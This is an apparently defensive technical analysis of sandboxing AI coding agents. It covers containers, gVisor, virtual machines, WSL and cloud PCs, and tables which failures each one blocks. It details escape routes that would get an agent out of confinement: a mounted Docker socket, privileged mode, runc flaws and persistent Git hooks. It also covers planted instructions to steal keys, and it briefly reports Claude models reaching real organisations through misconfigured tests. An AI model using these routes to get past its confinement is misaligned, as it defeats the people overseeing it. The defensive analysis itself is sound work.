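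Anthropic's sample Docker command would need some changes for this project. It mounts the code read-only, which works for reviewing code but not for an agent that edits files. It also forbids running programs from the temporary folder, which some builds do.

With either tool, mounting the project also gives the agent access to any passwords inside it. The developer can hide a .env file by mounting an empty file over it, an exception that Codex's unelevated Windows sandbox can't enforce.

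### The harness inside the container

Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap to sandbox individual commands, so the harness runs outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, so do hooks and MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the agent extra tools. A Docker container usually encloses the whole agent, including these programs.

If the harness runs inside the container, its login details are there too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a developer turns off Codex's sandbox in a container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials. Anthropic suggests keeping keys outside the container, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. The agent can then use a service without seeing the key, although it can still misuse whatever access the proxy gives it.

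OpenAI's example container for developers includes bubblewrap so that Codex can sandbox its commands inside the container. This works only if the container allows bubblewrap to create namespaces, which many containers don't. Claude Code has a weaker mode for this situation, but in that mode sandboxed commands can read information about other processes in the container. Anthropic advises using it only when the outer container is already a sufficient boundary.

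OpenAI's cloud version of Codex separates package installation from the agent's work. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the developer configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This prevents a manipulated agent from leaking those secrets, but a malicious package could probably still read and send them during setup.

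Containers also make it practical to give each task a fresh environment, without the privileged service that per-task Windows accounts would need. In tests by Young and colleagues, creating and removing a Docker container took about one second. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a sandbox shared by several users can carry data or harmful changes from one user to another.

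### Windows containers

Windows containers can run with either process isolation or Hyper-V isolation. With process isolation, the container shares the host's kernel. Windows builds this kind of container from a silo, an extended job object that gives a group of processes its own view of files, the registry and named system objects. With Hyper-V isolation, Windows runs the container in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. Microsoft recommends Hyper-V isolation for hostile code, and Docker uses it by default on desktop editions of Windows.

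Process isolation starts faster and uses less memory than Hyper-V isolation, but the Windows version in the image has to be compatible with the host's, so the developer may have to rebuild the image after a Windows update on the laptop. Hyper-V isolation allows a wider range of Windows versions in the image because the container has its own kernel.

Both types suit servers better than a developer's desktop, because a server usually runs one known program and its operator can prepare an image for it. Microsoft's base images derive from its server products and can take up several gigabytes. They don't provide an ordinary desktop, so an agent can't test a program with windows and buttons in the normal way. The developer must also reinstall compilers, development kits and other tools already on the laptop, and some have licences or installers that don't suit a container.

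For this reason, Windows containers are a poor replacement for Codex's elevated sandbox, which uses the tools the developer already has. They better suit a company that already builds its Windows software in containers, because it can mount a project in its existing build image and let the agent work there.

### One kernel and three common mistakes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape a container, because containers share the host's kernel. Dropping capabilities and filtering system calls reduce the kernel code an attacker can reach, but the agent still needs many kernel functions to open files and run programs. Restricted tokens and separate accounts on Windows have the same weakness.

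Configuration mistakes can open a container without any kernel flaw:

- **A mounted control socket.** Docker's background service usually runs as root and accepts instructions through a socket. Anthropic warns that giving an agent this socket effectively gives it access to the host, because the agent can ask the service to start another container with far more access.
- **Privileged mode.** This Docker option restores all capabilities, gives access to the host's devices and turns off the default system-call filter. It is meant for special administrative tasks.
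- **Broad mounts.** If the developer mounts the whole home folder for convenience, the login keys and photographs are back in the agent's view. A writable mount also lets the agent change them.

Coding agents often have a reason to use the control socket, because many projects start a database or web server in Docker before running their tests. The `docker` command is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to exclude it. This lets the tests run, but each Docker command then runs outside the sandbox and has to be judged on its own.

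The software that creates containers can also have flaws. Docker normally uses a program called runc, which sets up the namespaces and mounts before the container's own program starts. In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three vulnerabilities that could let code escape:

| Number | What runc failed to check properly |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | A mount that hides sensitive kernel files |
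| CVE-2025-52565 | The mount for the container's console |
| CVE-2025-52881 | The destination of runc's writes to kernel settings |

The maintainers fixed all three in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, so an agent's owner should update the container software as well as the kernel. The maintainers also recommended user namespaces that don't map the host's root account into the container, because the container's processes then lack the rights to change the most sensitive kernel files. The bubblewrap sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code don't use runc.

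### How gVisor reduces contact with the host kernel

gVisor, a container sandbox from Google, puts another program between the agent and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, imitates much of the Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary process. When the agent's program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry answers. In the Systrap design, which gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes, the host kernel uses a seccomp feature to interrupt the program and hand control to gVisor.

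The Sentry can handle many system calls itself. The version that Young and colleagues tested offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls but needed only 55 kinds of call to the host, and a filter blocked all other host calls. An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry, and would then still be inside a restricted process. This is safer than letting hostile code call the host kernel directly, but the Sentry can have flaws too. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a tool that the Chinese company Ant Group uses to search gVisor for bugs automatically.

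Calculations that need no help from the kernel run at normal speed, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*. File access can be much slower. Young and colleagues compared gVisor with an ordinary Docker container in 2019:

| Operation | Result with gVisor |
|---|---|
| Simple system call | At least 2.2 times slower |
| Opening and closing a file from the host | 216 times slower |
| Opening and closing a file in gVisor's own memory | 12 times slower |
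| Large download | 2.8 times slower |
| Loading a Python library from the host | Usually 2 to 4 times slower |
| Creating and removing a container | About 10% slower |

Opening and closing a host file took 518 microseconds with gVisor and 2.4 without it. A build that does this 20,000 times would spend about 10 seconds on it with gVisor, instead of about 0.05 seconds. The Python result is probably a better guide to ordinary work, because loading a library involves computation as well as opening files.

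gVisor has changed since then. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster way of intercepting system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents for healthcare, reports that gVisor made sequential file reads 20–40% slower and added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection. That hardly mattered there, because the agents spent 500–3,000 milliseconds waiting for each answer from the model. A coding agent that repeatedly builds a large project would probably notice the cost more. Anthropic still warns that work with heavy opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

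The Sentry also has to behave like Linux for every tool that the agent may run. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared 74,379 coding tasks with and without gVisor. At first, 85.18% passed with gVisor and 86.78% without it. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, 86.91% passed with gVisor. The results are encouraging for coding agents, although Tencent is a committed user of gVisor and did not measure how long the tasks took.

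Some of the faults were hard to recognise. In one, a terminal program used almost a whole processor core while idle, because gVisor handled one system call slightly differently from Linux. A developer who adopts gVisor should therefore also run the project's usual tests in an ordinary container, to distinguish failures caused by gVisor from failures in the project.

gVisor runs only on Linux. On a Windows laptop, it would have to run inside the Linux virtual machine that Docker already uses, where it would protect that machine's kernel rather than the Windows kernel.

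## How virtual machines isolate an agent

Docker runs Linux containers on a Windows laptop inside a virtual machine because they need a Linux kernel. The virtual machine also limits what an attacker gains from a kernel flaw. The agent's programs send their requests to the guest kernel instead of the Windows kernel, which protects the developer's files. The guest kernel controls only the virtual machine's own files and devices.

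### What an attacker has to defeat

If a malicious package exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it can read every file and process in the guest, including any password the developer put there. It still can't open a photograph on the host, because the guest's kernel has no access to the host's disk or memory.

The processor enforces much of this separation. The guest's kernel controls which memory each guest program can use, but the hypervisor keeps a second table that limits which physical memory the guest as a whole can use. The host's memory isn't in that table, so even an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can't address it. If the guest tries an operation that would affect the real machine, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor.

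A guest also needs a disk and usually a network connection, which software on the host imitates. When the guest writes to its disk, this software typically writes to a large file on the host. The software processes data that an attacker in the guest may have written, so a flaw in it can let the attacker escape the virtual machine. In 2015, researchers disclosed such a flaw, known as VENOM, in the virtual floppy-disk drive of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines.

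An attacker therefore usually has to control the guest and then exploit a second flaw, in the hypervisor, a virtual device or another service that the host offers. Gaining control of the guest may be easy, since many sandboxes run the agent as its administrator. Escaping to the host is harder if the host offers few devices. MXC, for instance, turns off the virtual graphics card when it starts a Windows guest. According to its developers, the security of Firecracker, Amazon's software for running microVMs, also depends on a well-configured Linux host.

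Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for Claude Code and one of the harder options to set up.

### Windows Sandbox and OpenAI's objections

Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows. It opens a fresh Windows desktop and deletes everything inside when the session ends. Wiesen considered it for Codex and acknowledged that it was "a much stronger box" than AppContainer and ran a far wider range of software.

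OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox for Codex because Codex has to work on the developer's project with the developer's own tools. Windows Sandbox starts without either, so OpenAI would have had to set up each guest and connect it to the host. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so many Codex users couldn't have used it.

MXC can use Windows Sandbox too, though connecting the host to the guest takes several components. In the June 2026 version that Holmwood examined, one program on the host managed the virtual machine and another inside the guest ran the commands. MXC gave the guest read-only access to host folders containing the guest program and a copy of Python, and write access to a shared folder for the startup script and logs. Four network connections carried control messages, input, output and errors between host and guest.

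This is manageable for Python, which mostly works from a shared folder, but much harder for a project that needs Visual Studio, a hardware development kit and a licensed compiler. Installing those tools also changes the registry and adds services, so sharing their program folders isn't enough, and someone would have to reinstall them in each new guest. Wiesen's first objection is convincing for projects like these.

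It is weaker for projects that can use Linux tools, because a script can usually install those without anyone clicking through an installer. Several products already run agents this way:

- **Claude Cowork** runs in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Holmwood notes that Anthropic also filters the agent's system calls and limits its network access to an approved list.
- **Docker Sandboxes** can run Claude Code in a microVM and synchronise the project with the host. Each microVM has its own copy of Docker's background service, so the agent can start a test database in Docker without controlling the host's containers.
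- **Claude Code's cloud sessions** run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. The developer can connect a GitHub repository or have Claude Code upload the local one.

These products show that an agent can do useful work on a real project without running on the developer's own system. However, OpenAI wanted its agent to be able to use whatever Windows tools the developer has installed, which these products don't demonstrate.

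Windows Sandbox does not run on Windows Home, but WSL 2 does, and it also uses a virtual machine. WSL 2 is the current version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux and the fallback OpenAI suggests.

### WSL 2 and WSL containers

WSL 2 runs a real Linux kernel in a small virtual machine, but Microsoft designed it for convenience, and its default settings give an agent two ways to reach the host without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. WSL 2 makes the C: drive available at /mnt/c, where the agent can change any file that the developer could. It also lets Linux programs start Windows programs, so the agent can run PowerShell on the host under the developer's account.

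A developer can turn off both features in WSL's configuration file. But an agent with root access in the guest may be able to turn them on again, so the agent should run under an ordinary Linux account. Running Codex's or Claude Code's Linux sandbox inside WSL 2 also helps, because bubblewrap can make /mnt/c read-only or hide it.

WSL containers are a newer option with narrower defaults. Pogorelec (2026) reported their general release on 30 September 2026 in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*. According to Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime*, Windows creates a Linux virtual machine and a virtual disk for each container session. Containers therefore share a kernel only with others in the same session.

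When MXC starts such a container, it passes WSL a list of folders and marks each one as read-only or writable. C:\workspace, for example, appears in the container as /mnt/c/workspace. The container gets no network interface if the policy blocks all network access.

Allowing only certain websites was less secure in the June code because MXC put the filtering rules inside the container, which needed the right to change network settings. A hostile script with the same right could have removed the rules.

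Windows Firewall may not help much here. WSL's new networking system handles the guest's traffic through processes that run as the Windows user, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei*. A firewall rule that matches accounts would probably treat the agent's traffic as the developer's, the same problem that Codex's unelevated sandbox had.

A guest's kernel needs its own updates. ASCII.jp's *安定版に進化したWSLコンテナーの仕組み* (2026) tested a version of WSL with Linux kernel 6.18.40.1. Microsoft had released 6.18.54.1 on 7 October, but WSL's update command didn't install it. An old guest kernel makes it easier for an attacker to take over the guest and everything in it, though it doesn't directly expose the host.

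### MicroVMs

A microVM leaves out most of the hardware that an ordinary virtual machine emulates. Firecracker, which Amazon runs in production, uses one host process for each microVM. Firecracker needs a Linux host, so a Windows harness can't use it directly.

Many microVMs also start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running guest's memory. For its Lambda MicroVMs, Amazon Web Services builds the customer's environment, starts the application and takes a snapshot, so each new microVM begins with the application already running. Any secrets in memory at that point would normally be in every copy, so it is safer to add keys after launch.

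MXC has two experimental microVM options for agents. One uses Nanvix, a small operating system from Microsoft Research. Microsoft says Nanvix supports more than 150 standard Unix system calls and can run unmodified Python, JavaScript and C programs. But Microsoft designed it for short cloud tasks, not general-purpose use, so a coding agent that runs Git, a shell and several build tools may need functions that Nanvix lacks.

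The other option uses Hyperlight, which Microsoft created to run a single function in its own virtual machine. DevClass's *Microsoft releases experimental Hyperlight Wasm* describes Hyperlight guests as having no operating system, only a small library. Because Python needs more than that, MXC adds Unikraft, which combines a program with only the parts of an operating system it uses. MXC restores the guest from a snapshot before each run, so one script can't leave altered data in memory for the next. This option suits an agent running a Python calculation better than one building a large project.

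### Start times and memory

Published start times for microVMs range from under a millisecond to several seconds, partly because they measure different things. Microsoft's *Hyperlight* (2025) reports 0.0009 seconds for a bare Hyperlight microVM. hyperlight-dev's *hyperlight-unikraft*, the documentation for the software that MXC uses, reports about 0.1 seconds per run with Python loaded, more than 100 times as long. mvm is a tool for running microVMs on Apple computers, and its developer published start times for several local products.

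| System | Reported start time | Who reported it | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperlight alone | 0.0009 seconds | Microsoft, February 2025 | Early open-source project |
| Hyperlight with Python | About 3 seconds to prepare, then 0.1 seconds per run | hyperlight-dev, undated | Experimental in MXC, October 2026 |
| Nanvix in MXC | About 0.1 seconds | Microsoft's documentation, October 2026 | Experimental in MXC, October 2026 |
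| Firecracker through mvm | 0.5 seconds | mvm's developer, undated | Firecracker is in production use at AWS |
| Docker Sandboxes | About 3 seconds | mvm's developer, undated | Released |

All these figures come from developers describing their own products or a competitor's, so they are only a rough guide. The Nanvix figure also depends on a snapshot available only on Windows. On Linux, Nanvix has to start from scratch each time.

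Start time matters most if the harness creates a new guest for every command. For a task with 200 commands, a three-second start would add 10 minutes and a 0.1-second start would add 20 seconds. Using one guest for the whole task would add only three seconds with the slower system, but a harmful change made by one command could affect the next. Holmwood found that MXC's Windows Sandbox option reused its guest between commands.

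Memory can be a tighter limit on a laptop. Microsoft's documentation lists about 100 MB for a Nanvix guest, so ten would need about 1 GB. A guest with a full Windows desktop needs far more, and the agent's own tools add to both totals. The WSL release that introduced WSL containers also returns unused memory from its virtual machine to Windows, which makes it easier to keep a guest running all day.

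### Cloud PCs

A cloud PC runs the virtual machine in a data centre. Microsoft's version for agents, Windows 365 for Agents, was generally available by June 2026. The agent gets a Windows machine that the customer's IT department manages through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. If an attacker takes over the agent, Microsoft expects the damage to stay within that cloud machine, which the customer can discard.

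An attacker who escaped the hypervisor would be on a server in Microsoft's data centre and still couldn't reach the files on the developer's laptop. But companies usually give such an agent access to email, shared documents or internal websites, because it needs them for most office work. The attacker can misuse that access from the cloud PC without escaping the hypervisor.

A cloud PC also runs Windows programs, so it suits an agent that works in Excel or an old accounting program better than a Linux guest does. It is less convenient for a developer with unfinished changes on a laptop, who has to upload them first and download the agent's work afterwards.

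Cloud machines and local ones differ in how they get the agent's files, and this affects the damage an agent can do:

| Form | How the project reaches the guest | What the guest can change on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Sandbox | Shared folders | Any folder shared as writable |
| WSL 2, default settings | The C: drive at /mnt/c | Whatever the developer can change |
| WSL containers in MXC | Listed folders | Listed folders marked as writable |
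| Nanvix in MXC | MXC copies files in and copies changes back | Writable files, after the run ends |
| Hyperlight in MXC | Listed folders | Listed folders not marked as read-only |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Upload or cloud storage | Nothing directly |

### A sound guest with a writable folder

Suppose a developer keeps two projects, shop and client, in C:\src. The developer wants an agent to repair the shop project in Windows Sandbox, and shares the whole folder to avoid changing the settings later. The configuration file also turns off the network:

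```
<Configuration>
  <MappedFolders>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\src</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\src</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>false</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
  </MappedFolders>
  <Networking>Disable</Networking>
</Configuration>
```

The shop project contains a malicious package, and the agent runs its setup script inside the guest. The script tries six things:

| What the script tries | Result | Reason |
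|---|---|---|
| Change Windows system files | Succeeds in the guest only | The guest has its own copy of Windows |
| Read the developer's login key in C:\Users\me\.ssh | Fails | The developer didn't share that folder |
| Send files to the attacker's server | Fails | The guest has no network |
| Change the price list in C:\src\shop | Succeeds on the host | The folder is writable |
| Encrypt the files in C:\src\client | Succeeds on the host | The folder is writable |
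| Plant a Git hook in C:\src\shop\.git | Succeeds on the host | The folder is writable |

When the script writes to C:\src, the guest passes the request to software on the host, which changes the real file. Shared folders are supposed to work this way, so the hypervisor doesn't block the write.

The developer then closes Windows Sandbox, and Windows deletes the guest, but the hook remains in C:\src\shop\.git. The next time the developer commits a change, Git runs the hook on the host under the developer's ordinary token. The hook can read the login key and send it to the attacker over the host's network connection, even though both of the script's attempts to steal data failed inside the guest.

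Codex's native Windows sandboxes would have blocked the agent from writing the hook, because they deny it write access to an existing .git folder. A virtual machine doesn't provide this protection unless the developer adds it.

Sharing only C:\src\shop would have protected the client's files but wouldn't have stopped the hook. It is safer to share the project as read-only and give the agent a separate, empty folder for its results. The agent copies the project into the guest, makes its changes there and saves them as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. Git rejects patches that would change the .git folder, but a patch can still add harmful code to a test or build script, so the developer has to read it carefully before applying it.

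Nanvix in MXC also works on a copy, but MXC copies writable files back automatically. According to Holmwood, it does this even if the command reports an error, and skips it only if the run times out or fails in certain other ways, such as a crash. Working on a copy stops the agent from changing the host's files during the run, but harmful changes can still reach them afterwards. If the developer has edited the same file in the meantime, copying it back may also overwrite those edits.

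### Credentials and network routes

An agent often needs to download private code or upload its work, so developers pass credentials into the guest. The hypervisor protects the developer's laptop, but a malicious package in the guest can still steal a GitHub token stored there. An attacker can then use the token from any computer to access the developer's GitHub account.

SSH can instead forward requests from the guest to a program on the host that holds the key. The guest never receives the key, but while the connection is open, any program in the guest that can reach the connection can normally use the key to sign in to other servers. The developer can limit this by having the host program ask for confirmation before each use of the key.

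Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the developer's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and give the guest a credential with narrower access to the repository. A compromised agent could still upload harmful code to that repository, but it couldn't take the full token and use it on the developer's other projects.

Many virtual machines also let the guest connect over the network to the host and to other local devices, such as a file server or a printer. An agent in the guest may then be able to reach a test database that has no password, as an agent running under a separate account can.

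MXC's Windows Sandbox option can't turn the network off, because it uses the network to send commands to the guest. In the June code, the guest's own firewall blocked all connections except those with the host. The guest could still reach any host service that accepted its connections. Changing the firewall requires administrator rights in the guest, so the agent's commands could remove the block if they had those rights. Those rights wouldn't be enough to remove a limit set outside the guest, such as a proxy on the host that controls the guest's only connection.

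Virtual machines also don't affect what the harness sends to the model. Anthropic warns that prompts and the files Claude reads still go to the model's provider, whichever sandbox the developer uses.

### Discarding the guest

Deleting a guest removes everything on its own disk, including installed packages, changed settings, new accounts and hidden startup programs. Shutting down the guest also stops its background processes. The developer doesn't have to find ACL entries or remove accounts in a particular order, as they would with Codex's elevated sandbox, because the guest's changes to its own system don't affect the host's.

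Some virtual machines, however, keep their state between sessions. WSL 2 keeps its disk when it shuts down, so packages the agent installed are still there after a restart. To discard the disk, the developer has to run `wsl --unregister`, which deletes the whole Linux installation, including any work stored there. AWS suspends an idle Lambda microVM and later restores its memory and disk, so malicious code that was running before the suspension would continue when the machine resumes.

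In June, MXC's cleanup of Windows Sandbox ended processes by name across the whole computer, so it could also have closed a Windows Sandbox that the developer had opened for something else.

Files in writable shared folders survive the guest's deletion, as the Git hook did. So does anything the agent sent out, such as an email, a copied document or a commit on GitHub. If an attacker may have read a token in the guest, the developer has to revoke it with the service that issued it, because deleting the guest doesn't cancel it.

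Deleting a guest can also destroy the evidence of what happened, so a company that wants to investigate needs to keep logs outside the guest. For WSL containers, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint can record process, file and network activity inside the container and link it to the Windows host, according to IT-Administrator. For other guests, the harness can save each command and its output in a host folder that the guest can't change.

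## Six failures under each mechanism

How much a sandbox protects a developer depends on what goes wrong. Closing a virtual machine discards almost everything an agent did inside it, but a Git hook the agent planted in a shared folder stays on the host.

Suppose an agent is working on the project in C:\src\shop. The developer keeps photographs and a login key in C:\Users\me on the same laptop. The agent could run in five configurations:

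| Configuration | What the agent can read | What it can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | Whatever the developer can | The project, except .git, .codex and .agents | Off, but programs can ignore the block |
| Token with a separate account | Shared program folders and most of the developer's profile, but not .ssh | The project, except .git, .codex and .agents | Off, because the firewall blocks it |
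| AppContainer | Windows' program folders, the project and any tool folders that the harness opens | The project | Off |
| Container | The image and the project | The project | Off |
| Virtual machine | The guest's own system and the project | The project | Off |

The first two rows follow OpenAI's unelevated and elevated modes. In the elevated mode, commands run under the CodexSandboxOffline account. The AppContainer lacks the internetClient capability. Docker runs the Linux container under an ordinary user without access to Docker's control socket. The virtual machine is a disposable guest such as Windows Sandbox, and the developer shares only C:\src\shop with it. None of the agents has administrator rights.

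| What goes wrong | Token only | Token with a separate account | AppContainer | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistyped command tries to delete the photographs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A planted instruction tells the agent to read the login key and send it out | Key stolen | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent changes a build script, and the developer later runs it | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
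| Hostile code exploits a flaw in the kernel it runs on | Attacker controls Windows | Attacker controls Windows | Attacker controls Windows | Attacker controls Docker's Linux virtual machine | Attacker controls the guest |
| The agent misuses a GitHub token that the developer gave it | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| The harness makes the wrong folder writable | Folder exposed | Folder exposed | Folder exposed | Folder exposed | Folder exposed |

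### Deleted photographs and stolen keys

A restricted token is enough to protect the photographs, unless they are in a folder that the Everyone group can write to. The more elaborate mechanisms add little protection against this kind of mistake.

An agent that makes a mistake inside the project can delete source files in all five configurations, and Git can restore only what the developer has committed. Codex's two sandboxes block writes to .git, so the project's history should survive. In the other three configurations, the agent can also destroy the history unless somebody makes .git read-only.

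To steal the key, an attacker needs the agent to read it and then send it out. The token alone doesn't reliably prevent either step, but the other four configurations prevent both. If the developer opens the network for a download, only the limit on reading remains. With Codex's separate accounts, that limit still protects the key in .ssh, but not every password in the profile. In an AppContainer, container or virtual machine, the agent can send only what was already inside or what somebody has shared with it.

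Anthropic warns that any isolation that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read. That data still includes any password inside the project.

### A build script that runs later

An agent with permission to edit a project can also edit its build script. When the developer later runs that script outside the sandbox, none of the five mechanisms restricts what it does.

If the agent runs under a separate account, Windows normally records that account as the owner of files the agent creates, so the developer could list them. But Windows doesn't use a file's owner to decide whether the developer may run it, and a file that the agent edits in place keeps its old owner.

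The harness may run what the agent has written. When developers run Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, they have to let it write to some of its own configuration folders. A compromised session could add a hook or helper program there, which would run the next time the developer started Claude Code without the sandbox. Anthropic advises denying writes to important configuration paths and reviewing writable folders after an unattended run.

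OpenAI relies partly on the model's training here, expecting a well-trained model to use its access as the user intended. Training may stop a model from inserting harmful code itself, but it doesn't help when a package's setup script changes the build script, because the model may not have read either script.

The developer can review the agent's work as a patch, which depends on careful reading, or also run the changed build inside the sandbox, which is safe only if the build never runs outside it. Either approach can be used with any of the five mechanisms.

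### A flaw in the kernel

An attacker who takes control of the Windows kernel defeats the token, the separate account and the AppContainer, even when they are combined. AppContainer has a slight advantage under MXC, which can block some of the kernel code an attacker might exploit.

On a Windows laptop, an attacker who escapes from the Docker container is still inside Docker's Linux virtual machine, but may be able to use any folders that Docker shares with it. On a Linux computer, Docker normally runs containers without a virtual machine, so the same escape gives the attacker direct access to the developer's files.

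In a virtual machine, the attacker still needs a second flaw to reach the photographs. This is the only one of the six failures for which the virtual machine is clearly better than an AppContainer with the same folders and no network.

### Misuse of a credential that the agent may hold

Suppose the developer gives the agent a GitHub token to upload finished work and allows connections to GitHub. The agent then follows a planted instruction to delete a branch or upload harmful code. To the operating system, this is an ordinary encrypted connection to an approved site, so none of the five mechanisms would block it.

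OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, keeps credentials outside the environment where model-written code runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). Like Anthropic's proxy, this protects the credentials from theft but doesn't prevent a harmful upload.

GitHub has to enforce the useful limits, because it decides what the token permits. A token that can only propose changes for review is much less useful to an attacker than one that can delete branches. Microsoft has announced Dynamic Permissions, a similar approach for company systems. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that an agent receives only the authority that an approved task needs, and loses it when the task ends. The agent can't receive authority that its user lacks, and actions with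 serious consequences can require a person's approval.

Help Net Security notes that least privilege doesn't remove the risk, because an agent with proper access can still read a malicious instruction in an outside document. An agent approved to upload code to the shop repository needs permission to do so, and an attacker can use that permission until it expires.

### A boundary drawn in the wrong place

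A sandbox can also correctly enforce the wrong limits. *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a case in Codex. When the model supplied a working directory for a command, Codex could let the command write to that directory, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started. The model could therefore influence a limit meant to confine it.

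The database lists this as a failure to validate input, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has based the boundary on the folder where the user started the session and validated it. The block on network access worked throughout.

Codex had no native Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined the team that month, but the same class of error could do more lasting harm on Windows. If a harness adds an ACL entry to the wrong folder, the entry remains even after a later version corrects the calculation, whereas a wrong mount in a container disappears when the container stops.

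Containers and virtual machines have another small advantage because the developer usually chooses their shared folders before the model has produced any text, whereas Codex prepares a sandbox for each command. A developer can still make the mistake by hand, for instance by sharing all of C:\src. People who test models can make configuration mistakes too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that misconfigured evaluations let Anthropic's models reach real organisations.

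Microsoft's announcement of the October release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), states that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". MXC keeps its policy where the agent can't change it. This protects the policy only after the harness has written it. If the harness copies a folder name from the model's output into the policy, MXC will enforce the policy with that folder name included.

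How a sandbox handles missing or invalid settings also matters. If Anthropic's runtime finds no settings file in the usual place, it starts with the network blocked and writing limited to a few built-in folders. If the file is invalid, the runtime refuses to start. Both errors leave the agent with too little access, which the developer will soon notice, whereas an error that gives too much access can go unnoticed for months because every command succeeds.

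### What Microsoft promises to repair

Developers can correct their own settings, but they depend on Microsoft to fix flaws in Windows. Under its servicing criteria, last revised on 20 May 2026, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance, where commercially reasonable, if a reported flaw violates the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it normally leaves the flaw for a future version of Windows.

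| Separation | Does Microsoft list it as a security boundary? |
|---|---|
| One user's data from another user | Yes |
| One login session from another | Yes |
| An AppContainer from what lies outside it | Yes |
| One process from another | Yes |
| The kernel from programs without administrator rights | Yes |
| One Hyper-V guest from another, including Hyper-V containers | Yes |
| Windows Server Containers, which share the host's kernel | No |
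| A process with a restricted token from the rest of its user's files | Not named |

Microsoft also says that a component is a security boundary only if Microsoft names it as one, so a restricted token doesn't count. The closest entry is a security feature called Windows Resource Access Control, and Microsoft does intend to fix flaws in it. The feature is meant to stop a user or group from accessing a file or similar object without permission. A kernel error that skipped a token's second check might violate this goal, but the goal may not cover a synthetic SID, which represents neither a user nor a group. Microsoft doesn't address that case.

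The elevated Codex sandbox therefore has a firmer guarantee behind it than the unelevated one. A Windows flaw that let CodexSandboxOffline open the developer's login key would cross the boundary between users. Protection for a neighbouring project in C:\src is less certain, because the account has permission to write there and only the restricted token stops it.

The promise doesn't cover access that somebody has authorised, such as the read access that Codex's setup gives the sandbox accounts. OpenAI, not Microsoft, would be responsible for fixing a calculation error in Codex.

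Agent accounts and sessions fit the list well. When Microsoft announced its agent workspace in 2025, it said it would defend the workspace's underlying boundaries under these criteria. The criteria don't name MXC, whose preview came after the last revision. They would cover a flaw in AppContainer itself, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for an MXC policy that allows too much.

The entry for virtual machines covers only attacks by one guest on another, but a developer with a single guest cares more about attacks on the host. An attacker who controlled the host could reach every guest on it, so an escape would probably also violate the promise to protect guests from each other, although this isn't explicit in the entry.

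Administrator rights weaken all of this. Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between an administrator and the Windows kernel as a security boundary, and it doesn't promise to fix bypasses of User Account Control, the prompt that appears before a program receives administrator rights. A developer who normally works as an administrator should avoid running the agent under that account without further limits.

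### What each configuration costs

| Configuration | Administrator approval | Windows edition | Start time | Use of the developer's tools | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token only | None | Home is enough | Short, after ACL changes that can be slow on a large project | Most installed tools work, with some failures | ACL entries |
| Token with a separate account | Once, at setup | Home is enough, but company policy may block it | Short, plus a sign-in for each command | Most installed tools work after setup grants read access | Accounts, a group, a firewall rule, stored passwords and ACL entries |
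| AppContainer | None, unless the harness adds firewall rules | Home is enough for AppContainer itself | Short | Tools work if the harness opens every folder they need | A registered name and sometimes ACL entries |
| Linux container | Usually to install Docker or WSL | Home is enough | About 1 second | Linux tools in the image only | Images and stored data, until somebody deletes them |
| Virtual machine | Usually to turn on the feature | Home lacks Windows Sandbox but can run WSL 2 | About 0.1 to 3 seconds for small guests | Tools need installing in the guest | A disk, unless the guest is disposable |

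The container's start time is from the 2019 tests by Young and colleagues, and the start times for small virtual machines are developers' claims. A full Windows desktop probably takes longer to start. The agent's changes to the project remain in every configuration.

Anthropic rates the setup effort for its own options in much the same order: minimal or low for its command sandbox, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. Its cloud sessions also run in virtual machines but need no setup, because Anthropic manages them. Much of the difficulty of using a virtual machine is therefore in preparing it, which a company can do once for many developers if they use similar tools.

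### Is confinement on the developer's own system enough?

OpenAI argues for confining commands in the environment where the developer already works. Many developers customize their laptops and change them whenever they like. Wiesen's objection to Windows Sandbox also applies to containers, because somebody has to recreate the developer's setup inside them.

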